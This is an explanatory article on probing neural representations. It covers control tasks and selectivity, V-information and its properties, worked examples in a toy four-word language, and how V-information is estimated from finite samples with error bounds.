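# V-information, Pareto probing and conditional probing: measuring what a probe can extract from a neural representation

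## Probes, control tasks and the selectivity score

Probing is a way to find out what information a neural network's internal states carry. A network processes its input in layers, and each layer computes a vector (a long list of numbers), called a representation, for the input or some part of it. A language model computes one for every word at every layer, but the numbers have no labels explaining what they mean. To find out whether a layer separates nouns from verbs, a researcher freezes the network, runs it on sentences whose words annotators have already tagged, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict each word's tag from its vector alone. The probe's score is its accuracy on words outside its training set. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes probing as one of the most prominent methods for analysing language models and covers both its uses and its limitations.

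Probing can also be used to study properties other than grammar. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, showed three vision-language models pictures of simple solids, asked whether a particular object was in the picture, and trained linear probes on the models' hidden states. For one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the probe identified the object's colour with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, compared with 0.12 for guessing, and its shape with almost no errors.

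A high score of this kind has two possible explanations. The representation may encode the property, so the probe only has to extract it, or the probe may have learned the task from its training labels, using the representation only to tell inputs apart. These are hard to distinguish in part-of-speech tagging because most words nearly always take the same tag. A probe that can recognise *table* from its vector, and was trained on examples where *table* is a noun, will tag it correctly even if the network has learned no grammar. Hewitt's blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* compares this to training a classifier on a camera's photographs, which doesn't show that the camera has learned to classify images.

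### Uncertainty in bits

Information theory supplies the vocabulary for "what a representation holds". Entropy measures the uncertainty about a property Y before anyone looks at the representation:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

If a word is equally likely to be a noun or a verb, its part of speech has an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy falls to 0.81 bits if the word is a noun three times in four.

Log loss is −log₂ of the probability that a predictor gave to the true label. A probe that gives "noun" a probability of 3/4 and "verb" 1/4 has a loss of 0.42 bits when the word is a noun and 2 bits when it is a verb. If three in four words are nouns, its average loss is 0.81 bits, which equals the entropy of the labels and is the lowest average a fixed forecast can achieve. The average loss would be 1 bit if the probe always gave "noun" a probability of 1/2, and 1.67 bits if it always gave "noun" 99%.

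Mutual information is the fall in the entropy of Y when the representation R becomes known:

I(Y; R) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

Here H(Y | R) is the average entropy of Y that remains after observing R. If a representation reduces the uncertainty about a tag from 1 bit to 0.81 bits, it has 0.19 bits of mutual information with the tag. By the data processing inequality, no function of R has more mutual information with Y than R itself. If the vectors entering a layer jointly carry 0.19 bits about the tag, the layer's output can carry at most 0.19 bits about it.

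Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proposed to treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information. A probe's expected log loss cannot fall below H(Y | R), so H(Y) minus that loss is a lower bound on the mutual information, and the best probe gives the tightest bound. They concluded that one should always use the most accurate probe available, however complex. For English, they estimated the entropy of the part-of-speech tag at 3.61 bits. A deep probe on BERT, a language model from 2018, left 0.23 bits of it unexplained. A probe on fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever the sentence, left only 0.39 bits unexplained, so most of the information a tagger needs evidently comes from the word itself.

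On this view, the two explanations of a high score are no longer distinct, since learning the task and finding the information are the same thing. But suppose that a network never gives the same vector to two different words-in-context. Then some function recovers the sentence from its vectors, so by the data processing inequality the vectors hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. This argument doesn't require the network to have learned anything. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the representation.

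Their own measurements also departed from the theory. In Basque, the probe on BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty and the one on fastText left 0.29. Because BERT's vectors determine the words, the inequality implies that the true value for BERT is no higher than the one for fastText. They attributed the reversal to the difficulty of learning the right function from a finite training set, and called for a rigorous account of "ease of extraction".

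### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) addresses the two explanations by testing how well the probe does on a task that the network cannot have learned.

The construction rests on the difference between a word type, the word as a dictionary entry, and a word token, one occurrence of it in a text. For every type in the vocabulary, Hewitt and Liang drew one of the 45 tags of the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus of parsed English, at random and in proportion to how often each tag occurs. Every token of the type then received that tag, whatever the sentence. *Table* might become an adverb, and it would stay one throughout. They trained the same sort of probe on the same vectors with these labels. Because the labels are random, no network can have learned them beforehand. Because they are constant for each type, a probe can still succeed,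 provided that it recognises the word and remembers the label that goes with it. The score is then a subtraction:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A second control task is for dependency edge prediction, where the probe must identify the word on which a given word grammatically depends. The control randomly assigns each word type one of three rules, which attach the word to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

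Control accuracy cannot exceed the share of test tokens whose type also occurred in training, plus whatever guessing yields on the rest. This limits where control tasks are useful. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, argues that they do not apply to its probes, in part because its training and test sets share no word types. A probe cannot use memorised labels on words it has not seen, so its control accuracy would be no better than guessing.

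Hewitt and Liang ran their main experiments on the first contextual layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model with two such layers above context-free word vectors. They compared linear probes with multilayer perceptrons, which are small neural networks with one or more hidden layers. Some of the part-of-speech results follow, in per cent and percentage points.

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
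|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, default settings | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Perceptron, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Same, with dropout of 0.4 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Perceptron, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Accuracy on the real tags hardly changes from row to row, while control accuracy ranges from 64.0 to 93.4. The large perceptron is only a tenth of a point more accurate on the real tags than the default linear probe, and memorisation could account for the difference. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the probe during training and was then the usual way of restraining it, did not improve selectivity. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 improved it with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the other restraints that Hewitt and Liang tried could also produce selective probes, but none did so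 over a broad range of settings, so the experimenter has to search for settings that work. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead scoring a probe by the length of the code needed to transmit the labels, partly on the ground that this requires no such search.

For dependency edges, the more accurate probe was less selective. With default settings, a bilinear probe (the counterpart of a linear one for pairs of words) reached 89.0% accuracy with a selectivity of 6.6. The perceptron with one hidden layer reached 92.3% but did even better on the control task, for a selectivity of −0.7. Hewitt and Liang allowed that one might still prefer a perceptron here, since a bilinear probe seems unable to extract some of the information about syntax.

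### Choosing a probe and comparing layers

Hewitt and Liang proposed selectivity as a guide for designing probes and interpreting their results. To design a probe, a researcher holds the representation fixed, varies the probe, and prefers one that is accurate on the real task and inaccurate on the control task. Hewitt and Liang also used selectivity to question a ranking of representations, but they did not propose it as a way to rank them.

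Earlier studies had found that part-of-speech probes do better on ELMo's first layer than on its second. Hewitt and Liang found the same with a linear probe, which reached 97.2% on the first layer and 96.6% on the second, but selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives control accuracies of 71.2% on the first layer and 65.2% on the second. The first layer is closer to the input words, so words may be easier to identify from it, which may explain the probe's slightly higher part-of-speech accuracy there. Hewitt and Liang also tested an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's word vectors. A perceptron's selectivity was 1.6 on this random network and 8.8 on ELMo's second layer, although its accuracies, 97.1% and 97.0%, would by themselves suggest that training had added nothing.

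None of this settles which layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt writes in his post that the result fits the word-identity hypothesis without confirming it, and "merely reopens the question". *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) later revisited the question with a measure that conditions on the word's identity.

Comparing representations by selectivity has nonetheless become common. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) defines the linear decodability of a concept as the selectivity of a linear probe, and tracks it through 19 training checkpoints of two Pythia language models. The probe family stays the same while the representation changes. A rise in selectivity can mean that the concept has become easier to decode or that the word has become harder to recognise, because a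 fall in control accuracy raises the score as much as an equal rise in accuracy on the real task.

Pimentel and colleagues object to selectivity even as a way of choosing probes. They point out that the ideal solver of a control task is a look-up table with no learned parameters, which returns the label seen in training, or the most common label if the word is unknown. Maximising selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, since knowing a language partly means knowing its words. They add that control tasks remove ambiguity by always giving a word the same label, even a word like *love*, which can be a noun or a verb in English.

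The two sides also interpret the same errors differently. Hewitt and Liang found that the perceptron often mistook singular names ending in -s, such as the *Systems* in a company's name, for plural proper nouns, while the linear probe did so much less often. They suspected that the perceptron was combining a sign of plurality with a sign of being a name, and that its output therefore reflected the representation less faithfully. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the more complex probe makes fewer errors overall and so misleads less often. Both can be right because they use probes for different purposes. A few odd errors matter little when bounding the total information, but a probe that builds new features out of old ones makes it harder to learn how the network has arranged that information.

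### A language of four words

A small example shows what the subtraction measures. Suppose a language has four words, w1 to w4, which occur equally often. Each occurrence comes with one bit of context, C, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the word. The word w1 is always a noun and w2 is always a verb. The words w3 and w4 are ambiguous, like *love*. They are nouns when C = 0 and verbs when C = 1.

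We now compare three representations. B holds only the identity of the word, as a "one-hot" vector of four slots with a 1 in the slot for the current word and 0 elsewhere. R holds only C. BR holds both. The probe is linear and has enough data to find the best linear classifier.

With B, the probe is always right about w1 and w2 but does no better than chance on w3 and w4, so its accuracy is 75%. With R, it predicts "noun" when C = 0, which is right for every word except w2, and "verb" when C = 1, which is right for every word except w1, so its accuracy is again 75%. With BR, it is always right. For example, a linear rule can assign +2 to w1, −2 to w2 and 0 to w3 and w4, then add 1 if C = 0 and subtract 1 if C = 1. The total is positive for every noun and negative for every verb.

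For the control task, suppose the random draw makes w1 and w3 nouns and w2 and w4 verbs, regardless of C. A probe given the word gets every label right, while a probe given only C gets half right, because C is independent of the word.

| Representation | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (word only) | 75% | 100% | −25 |
| R (context only) | 75% | 50% | +25 |
| BR (both) | 100% | 100% | 0 |

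The representation that determines every tag has a selectivity of 0. It ranks below R, which does not distinguish the word that is always a noun from the word that is always a verb. Probes on B and R are equally accurate, but their selectivity scores differ by 50 points.

A different draw of control labels could change the selectivity scores, but their order would stay the same on average. The four words can be labelled as nouns or verbs in sixteen equally likely ways. Across these, control accuracy with R averages 68.75%, so its selectivity averages +6.25, while B stays at −25 and BR at 0. A more powerful probe would not change the scores, because the linear probe already reaches the highest accuracy that each representation allows.

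BR loses selectivity because it makes the word recognisable, but the probe needs to recognise the word to get the real tags right. The same linear family scores 100% on the control with B and 50% with R, so control accuracy depends on both the probe and the representation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a real model. A probe that works by prompting the language model reached 74.48% on control tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation was that control tasks implicitly assume a representation can't help predict random labels, and so attribute all control accuracy to the probe.

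A low score is therefore a reason for caution more than grounds for a conclusion. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes low selectivity to mean that it is unclear what the probe has exploited, and BR's score of 0 supports this reading. The review also takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. This is only partly true of R, which encodes the part of the tag that depends on context but does not distinguish w1 from w2.

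The selectivity score is not enough to describe the representation itself. An experimenter also has to find out which predictors can extract the property from it, how complex a predictor must be to reach a given accuracy, and how much the representation adds to a baseline that was already available. One such baseline is the identity of the word, which gives 75% accuracy by itself in the four-word language.

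## V-information: what a restricted family of predictors can extract

The argument of Pimentel and colleagues implies that mutual information cannot distinguish a useful representation from a useless one if both determine the sentence. Hewitt and colleagues give the extreme example of representing every possible sentence by a unique number. The number has as much mutual information with any property of the sentence as BERT's vectors do, but it would be of little practical help to a tagger. They conclude that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing.

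The difficulty comes from allowing the predictor to be any function, including one that turns the number back into the sentence and parses it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) keeps the form of Shannon's definitions but restricts the predictor to a stated set V, such as all linear classifiers or all neural networks of a given shape. Its measure, V-information, is how much a representation reduces uncertainty about a label when only predictors in V may use it. Researchers disagree about which set to choose, but the definitions are the same for every set.

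### The definitions

A predictor f takes a value r of the representation and returns a probability distribution over the labels, f[r], which gives label y probability f[r](y). A linear probe, for example, multiplies r by a weight matrix, adds a bias (one constant per label), and applies a softmax, which turns the resulting scores into positive probabilities that sum to one. Xu and colleagues also let every predictor take a null input, ∅, so f[∅] is the distribution that f predicts without the representation.

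A predictive family V is a set of predictors that satisfies one condition, which Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance:

for every f in V and every distribution P that f can return, some f′ in V returns P for all inputs, including ∅

If the family can make a forecast after seeing some input, it can also make that forecast while ignoring the input. Linear probes with a bias satisfy this condition because their weights can all be zero, leaving the bias to determine the forecast. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) point out in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* that neural networks with no frozen parameters satisfy it too. A linear probe without a bias generally does not, because with zero weights it can only give every label the same probability.

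The V-entropy of Y is the lowest expected log loss that the family can reach, either blind or with the representation R:

H_V(Y) = inf E[−log₂ f[∅](Y)]

H_V(Y | R) = inf E[−log₂ f[R](Y)]

E is the average over the joint distribution of representations and labels. The infimum, inf, runs over all f in V and is the largest number that none of their losses falls below. It replaces a minimum because a softmax never gives a label a probability of exactly 1, so a linear probe can bring its loss as close to zero as we like without ever reaching zero. The two lines may have different best predictors. V-information is the difference between them:

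I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

The arrow is there because, unlike mutual information, V-information can change when R and Y trade places.

V-information depends on the best predictor in the family, which may not be the one a system uses. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) gives an example of two systems with the same predictive family and the same input, which determines a yes-or-no label. Both have one bit of V-information, but one system's classifier is always right and the other's is wrong half the time.

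### The four-word language in bits

In the four-word language, let V be the set of all linear probes with a bias. Half of all occurrences are nouns, so the best forecast without seeing the input gives each tag a probability of 1/2, and H_V(Y) is 1 bit.

With B, the identity of the word, a probe can approach certainty on w1 and w2 but can do no better than 1/2 on w3 and w4, a loss of 1 bit each time. The average loss is 0.5 bits, so the V-information is 0.5 bits.

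R is the context bit C. Three in four occurrences are nouns when C = 0, and three in four are verbs when C = 1. The best forecast gives the more likely tag a probability of 3/4, so its expected loss is 0.811 bits. This leaves 0.189 bits of V-information.

With BR, which holds both, the linear rule from the previous section gives every noun a positive score and every verb a negative one. If we treat this score as the natural log of the odds that the word is a noun, the expected loss is 0.36 bits. Multiplying all the weights by five reduces the loss to 0.007 bits, and larger multiples bring it as close to zero as we like. The V-information is therefore 1 bit, the full entropy of the tag.

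B and R tie at 75% accuracy, but B has more than twice as much V-information. Accuracy depends only on whether the likelier tag is correct, while log loss also depends on how confident the forecast was. A probe on B can be certain about half the occurrences and has to guess the rest, which gives a lower average log loss than being moderately confident about all of them, as a probe on R is. Selectivity ranked the representations differently, putting R first and giving BR a score of 0.

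However, a representation can score well on V-information simply by making words recognisable. B's half bit comes entirely from looking the word up, and V-information includes all of it. V-information therefore does not replace the control task.

### Two special cases

If V contains every function, V-information is mutual information. To see why, fix a value r, let p be the true distribution of labels given r, and let q be the forecast. The expected log loss is

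H(p) + Σ p(y) log₂ (p(y)/q(y))

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. An unrestricted family contains the predictor that returns the true distribution for every r. The V-entropies for this family therefore equal the Shannon entropies, and their difference is the mutual information.

The other case is linear regression. Let Y be a number, and let each predictor return a normal distribution with a variance of 1/2 whose mean is a linear function of r. With natural logarithms, its log loss is the squared error (y − mean)² plus the constant ½ log π, so the best predictor is the least-squares fit. Blind, the best choice for the mean is the average of Y, and the expected squared error is the variance of Y. The constants cancel, leaving

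I_V(R → Y) = Var(Y) − mean squared residual = Var(Y) · R²

R² is the coefficient of determination, the share of the variance that the regression explains. If Y has a variance of 4 and the regression leaves a mean squared residual of 1, R² is 0.75 and the V-information is 3. Xu and colleagues call the V-information in this case the unnormalised R². It depends on the units of Y, so changing from metres to centimetres would multiply it by 10,000. The linear functions need an intercept because without one the family could not return the same mean for every input, as optional ignorance requires.

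### What optional ignorance guarantees

V-information is never negative. If a predictor in V outputs the forecast P without seeing the representation R, then by optional ignorance V also contains a predictor that outputs P for every value r of R. That predictor has the same loss, so the lowest loss with R cannot exceed the lowest loss without it.

Without the condition, V-information can be negative, because the family may have no way to ignore a useless input. Suppose the tag is "noun" or "verb" with equal probability, R is an unrelated random bit, and the family contains only one predictor. Without R, the predictor gives each tag a probability of 1/2, so its loss is 1 bit. With R, it gives a probability of 3/4 to "noun" if R = 1 and to "verb" if R = 0. Its loss is then 0.42 bits half the time and 2 bits the other half, for an average of 1.21 bits. The V-information from R to the tag is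 therefore 1 − 1.21 = −0.21 bits.

This example also violates a second property, that a representation independent of the label has no V-information. The property holds for any family with optional ignorance. If R is independent of Y, then for any f in V and any value r, the forecast f[r] has the same expected loss as it would if made without seeing R. By optional ignorance, V contains a predictor that makes this forecast without seeing R, so the loss is at least H_V(Y). Averaging over r shows that H_V(Y | R) is also at least H_V(Y). By non-negativity it is at most H_V(Y), so the two are equal and the V-information is zero.

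A third property is monotonicity. If a family U contains every predictor in V, each of U's two entropies is at most the corresponding entropy of V, because the infimum over a larger set cannot be higher. This property does not depend on optional ignorance.

Enlarging the family V can lower V-information, because V-information is a difference between two entropies and both may fall. Suppose three in four words are nouns, the rest are verbs, and R states each word's tag. Let V contain a predictor that copies the tag from R and three constant forecasts: "noun" with certainty, "verb" with certainty, and probability 1/2 for each. The two certain forecasts have infinite expected loss, so the best expected loss without R is 1 bit. With R the loss is zero, so the V-information is 1 bit. Adding all other constant forecasts to V lowers the best loss without R to 0.81 bits. The loss with R is still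 zero, so the V-information also falls to 0.81 bits.

The exception disappears if the label's own V-entropy stays fixed. When H_U(Y) = H_V(Y), the definitions give

I_U(R → Y) − I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y | R) − H_U(Y | R)

By monotonicity, the right-hand side is never negative. Probes for categories such as parts of speech usually meet this condition, because a free bias before the softmax can match any label frequencies, at least in the limit. Their blind V-entropy is then the ordinary entropy of the labels, whatever else the probe contains. Replacing linear probes with a family of multilayer networks that can reproduce every linear probe therefore never lowers V-information. For these probes, V-information also cannot exceed mutual information. The small family in the example above did exceed it, with 1 bit of V-information compared with 0.81 bits of mutual information.

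### Creating information by processing

The data processing inequality does not hold for V-information. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with messages encrypted under RSA, a public-key cipher. Anyone with unlimited computing power could recover the plain text from the encrypted text, so both have the same mutual information with any label, such as the topic of the message. Now let V be a class of ordinary language-processing models. They can predict the topic from the plain text but hardly at all from the encrypted text. If t is the decryption algorithm,

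I_V(t(X) → Y) > I_V(X → Y) ≈ 0

Hewitt and colleagues apply the same reasoning to probing. Like the decryption algorithm, the network makes a property of the sentence accessible to a simple probe.

V-entropy depends on the best predictor in the family, even if no one could identify it, so V-information does not measure how hard a predictor is to find. A program with the secret key written into it could decrypt the messages quickly. If V contained that program followed by a topic classifier, the encrypted text would have plenty of V-information about the topic. In the example, it has little because V excludes such programs.

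Whether processing "creates" information is partly a choice of words. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, prefer to say that it makes existing information more usable. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) likewise notes that learned representations cannot have more Shannon information about the label than the input does, but can have more usable information. Processing can also destroy usable information. Zhang and colleagues studied SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. With the language model T5 as the family, the full pairs had 0.969 bits of V-information about the label. Masking every word that the two sentences did not share reduced this to 0.289 bits.

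### A representation that linear probes cannot use

We can also define an encrypted representation S for the four-word language. Let the tag Y be 1 for a noun and 0 for a verb, and let K be a fair random bit independent of the word, the context and the tag, such as some irrelevant feature of the sentence. S stores two bits, K and Y XOR K, where Y XOR K is 1 if Y and K differ and 0 if they are equal. Y XOR K is the tag encrypted with the key K, so S contains both the encrypted tag and its key. The four possible values of S are equally likely.

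| Y XOR K | K | Tag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | verb |
| 1 | 1 | verb |
| 1 | 0 | noun |
| 0 | 1 | noun |

The tag is a noun exactly when the two stored bits differ, so S has 1 bit of mutual information with the tag, but 0 bits of V-information for linear probes. A linear probe gives each row a score, the log-odds of a noun, which is a weighted sum of the two bits plus a constant. Each bit is 1 in one of the two noun rows and one of the two verb rows, so the average score, m, is the same for nouns and verbs, whatever the weights. Log loss is a convex function of the score, so replacing every score with m cannot increase the expected loss. The result is a blind forecast, which has an expected loss of at least 1 bit, so every linear probe does too.

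A linear classifier can still beat chance on accuracy by getting three of the four rows right, which is again 75%. For example, it can give a score of −1 to the row 0, 0 and +1 to each of the two noun rows. Linearity then forces a score of +3 on the row 1, 1, which is a verb. The classifier gives "noun" a probability of 95% on that row, so its loss there is 4.4 bits. Its average loss is 1.44 bits, which is worse than ignoring S altogether. A linear probe that minimises log loss ends up with zero weights and does no better than chance.

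A network with one hidden layer can solve the problem. One hidden unit can compute the sum of the two bits, and another can compute that sum minus 1, or zero if the result would be negative. The first unit minus twice the second is 1 in the noun rows and 0 in the verb rows. As the output weights grow, the loss approaches zero, so S has 1 bit of V-information for this family.

| Representation | Best linear accuracy | V-information, linear probes | V-information, multilayer networks |
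|---|---|---|---|
| B (word only) | 75% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| R (context only) | 75% | 0.189 | 0.189 |
| BR (both) | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| S (encrypted tag and key) | 75% | 0 | 1.0 |

The first three representations have the same V-information in both columns because linear probes already extract all their mutual information with the tag. A linear probe extracts very different amounts of information from S and BR, but a multilayer network extracts the same amount from both. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) make the general point that two representations that look distinct to a rigid observer may be identical to a more expressive one.

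Xu and colleagues encountered this in experiments on fairness, which aimed to learn features that don't reveal a sensitive attribute such as race or gender. Existing methods train the features against an adversary, a network that tries to predict the attribute from them. On three standard datasets, the features generally protected the attribute against the kind of adversary used in training, but other kinds of network could still extract it, so a value of zero bits applies only to the family for which it was measured.

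They also tested V-information on 20-frame videos of two moving handwritten digits. When the digits move deterministically, every pair of frames has the same mutual information, so mutual information can't be used to recover the order of the frames. With a neural image model as the predictor family, V-information recovered the order of frames fewer than nine steps apart, though less regularly than when the motion was partly random.

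### When processing adds nothing

Processing creates usable information only if it does something that the family could not do for itself. Let φ be any function of the representation, and write f∘φ for the predictor that first applies φ and then f. Suppose f∘φ is in V for every f in V. Then

I_V(φ(R) → Y) ≤ I_V(R → Y)

This is because f∘φ achieves the same loss on R as f does on φ(R). The blind V-entropy is the same for R and φ(R), so applying φ cannot increase the V-information.

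Linear probes meet this condition when φ is linear. If φ(r) = Ar + c, a probe with weights W and bias b computes

W(Ar + c) + b = (WA)r + (Wc + b)

Rotating, stretching or shifting the vectors and then applying a linear probe is equivalent to applying another linear probe to r, so such a map creates no information for linear probes. If the map is invertible, it loses none either, because the same argument applies to its inverse. For example, replacing the two bits of S with their sum and difference still gives a linear probe 0 bits of V-information. But the hidden layer described above sets negative values to zero, which no linear map can do, and its output has 1 bit of V-information for linear probes.

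Unrestricted processing may leave nothing for the probe to do. *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (2020) shows that when the input determines the label, some representation brings the best achievable loss to zero. In the four-word language, the tag itself would be such a representation. But the family must at least be able to respond to its input. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* mentions a family of only constant predictors, which gains nothing from any input.

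The same condition shows why a very powerful family is of little use for comparing layers. Suppose V contains every predictor that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A network layer also runs in polynomial time, so V contains every predictor that first applies the layer and then applies another member of V. No layer can then have more V-information than the one before it, so the family has to be weaker than the network to detect information that the network makes easier to extract.

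*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar limit for the total information that a dataset contains for an observer with limited running time. This total is the length of the best program for modelling the data plus the data's expected log loss under that program. A one-to-one transformation can raise the total by at most a constant plus the length of a program that reverses the transformation, if the observer has the extra time to run that program. This limit therefore depends on whether the observer can undo the processing, whereas the limit on V-information depends on whether the observer can carry it out. A pseudorandom generator, which expands a short random seed into a long string that looks random to any efficient program, is easy to run but hard to reverse. The paper also proves that such a generator increases the unpredictable part of the total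 by nearly as many bits as it adds to the seed.

### Why direction matters

Mutual information is symmetric, but V-information need not be. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with one-way functions, which modern cryptography relies on. An efficient program can compute such a function, but no efficient program is known to recover the input from the output with more than a negligible chance of success. No one has proved that one-way functions exist.

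Let X be a string of n random bits, let h be a one-way function that shuffles the possible strings without merging any, and let V contain all polynomial-time predictors. V then contains a predictor that computes h, so X has n bits of V-information about h(X). In the reverse direction, the family would have to invert h. Xu and colleagues conclude that

I_V(X → h(X)) ≫ I_V(h(X) → X)

One-wayness guarantees a smaller gap than this notation suggests. A string drawn at random from a predictor's forecast of X is a correct guess with probability equal to the average probability that the forecast gives to the true string. For a one-way function, that average must eventually fall below 1/n, 1/n² and every other fixed power of 1/n. The expected log loss is at least minus the logarithm of the average, so it eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log₂ n. Finzi and colleagues prove a gap of this size.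 This gap grows without limit, but it may be small compared with n, because a one-way function can copy most of its input unchanged and scramble only the rest.

Finzi and colleagues also looked for the asymmetry in trained models, using a cellular automaton, which is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, where a cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Under one update rule, rule 30, the row after several steps is easy to compute from the starting row, but recovering the starting row from the later one is believed to be hard. Transformers trained on eight steps of the rule reached the lowest possible loss, the Shannon entropy, when predicting forwards, but their loss stayed above it when predicting backwards. In a separate experiment with 48 steps on a row of 64 cells, language models made no progress even in the forward direction, although the starting row fully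 determines the result.

These losses are only upper bounds on V-entropy, because each comes from one trained model, while V-entropy is defined by the best predictor in the family. A persistent gap may be due to a limit on what the family can compute, or only to training that failed to find a better predictor within it.

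## Estimating V-information from a finite sample

Experimenters never see the whole distribution of inputs or the best predictor in the family, so they must estimate V-information from a finite set of labelled examples and a trained probe.

### From a trained probe to a number of bits

Hewitt and colleagues point out that ordinary probing already estimates V-information if the score is log loss. The procedure has six steps.

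1. Choose the family V, for example all linear probes with a bias and a softmax, for reasons that do not depend on the results.
2. Split the labelled examples into a training set and a held-out set.
3. Train a probe from V to minimise its average log loss on the training set.
4. Compute the probe's average log loss on the held-out set. This estimates H_V(Y | R).
5. Estimate H_V(Y) by scoring a blind forecast on the held-out labels. For a probe with a free bias, the blind forecast is the frequency of each label in the training set.
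6. Subtract the loss in step 4 from the loss in step 5. Most software uses natural logarithms, which give a result in nats. Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts it to bits.

Suppose the task is to predict whether a word is a noun, and half of all words are. Predicting without the representation then gives a loss of 1 bit. If the probe's held-out loss is 0.20 nats, or 0.29 bits, the estimated V-information is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits.

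The held-out set should play no part in training. Researchers often stop training when the loss on a development set stops falling, so the probe's score on that set slightly overstates how well it does on new data. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, by Elena Voita and Ivan Titov, therefore reports accuracy on a separate test set instead of the development set that Hewitt and Liang used.

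Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, compute the same difference but treat it as an estimate of mutual information. A linear probe on the encrypted representation S from the previous section gives an estimate of about 0 bits. This is 1 bit too low as an estimate of mutual information, but it is correct for what Xu and colleagues measure, the V-information for linear probes. In experiments on a speech model, Choi and colleagues found that linear probes always gave lower estimates than fine-tuning the layers above the representation, which amounts to using a more powerful probe.

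### Accuracy and calibration

Accuracy is a poor substitute for log loss because it leaves the amount of information largely open. Suppose there are C labels, the probe's accuracy is a, and it never gives the true label a probability below ε. Choi and colleagues prove that the estimate Î then satisfies

H(Y) − a log C + (1 − a) log ε < Î < H(Y) − (1 − a) log 2

For two equally likely tags, an accuracy of 75% and an ε of 1%, Î can be anywhere between −1.41 and 0.75 bits. Such extremes are reportedly unlikely in practice, where accuracy often works well as a stand-in.

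The lower limit is so low because confident errors add a lot to the loss. For example, R, the context bit of the four-word language, has 0.189 bits of V-information. The best probe gives the more likely tag a probability of 3/4. A probe that gives it 99% has the same accuracy, but its loss is 1.67 bits, so the estimate is −0.67 bits. A probe that gives it only 60% has a loss of 0.88 bits, so the estimate is 0.12 bits.

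These two probes are badly calibrated, meaning their probabilities do not match how often the predicted tags occur. A mismatch in either direction adds a Kullback–Leibler divergence to the expected loss and so lowers the estimate. Good calibration is not enough, though, because a probe that ignores its input and always outputs the overall label frequencies is perfectly calibrated but extracts no information.

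Overconfidence is easy to correct in linear probes. Multiplying all the weights and biases by a constant between 0 and 1 makes every prediction less confident, and the resulting probe is still in the linear family. The experimenter should choose the constant on data not used for the final estimate.

### The error bound

Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of a slightly different estimate, which they call the empirical V-information. It uses the same N examples for both training and evaluation. It is the lowest average loss that any blind forecast from V achieves on those examples, minus the lowest that any predictor in V achieves with the representation.

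Suppose that no log probability from the family exceeds B in absolute value. Then for any δ between 0 and 0.5, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

|I_V − Î_V| ≤ 4ℜ + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

Here ℜ is the Rademacher complexity of the family's log probabilities, which measures how well the family can fit noise. To compute it, we assign a random sign, +1 or −1, to each example, find the predictor whose log probabilities best match the signs, and average the strength of the match over many draws. A large family can match almost any pattern of signs in a small sample. The complexity typically falls in proportion to 1/√N.

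The second term allows for an unrepresentative sample. It depends on the family only through B, because a larger B lets a single unusual example move the average loss further. With B = 5 nats, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 examples, it is

2 × 5 × √(2 × 3.00 / 10,000) = 0.245 nats

or 0.35 bits. This is nearly twice the V-information of R in the four-word language, even before adding the Rademacher term, and the guarantee holds with a probability of only 90%. With a million examples the second term falls to 0.035 bits.

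Researchers often care about smaller amounts. Zhang and colleagues use a threshold of 0.01 bits to decide whether a feature carries usable information. Reducing the bound's second term to that level would take about 12.5 million examples. Zhang and colleagues note that their conclusions are about the datasets, and that anyone extending them to the underlying distribution would need to account for the bound.

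A bound of 5 nats also requires every predictor to give every label a probability of at least 0.67%. An ordinary linear probe doesn't meet this condition because its weights can grow without limit, so the theorem covers only a version with limited weights or capped forecasts. In the four-word language, the cap lowers the V-information of BR, which holds both word and context, only from 1 bit to 0.99 bits.

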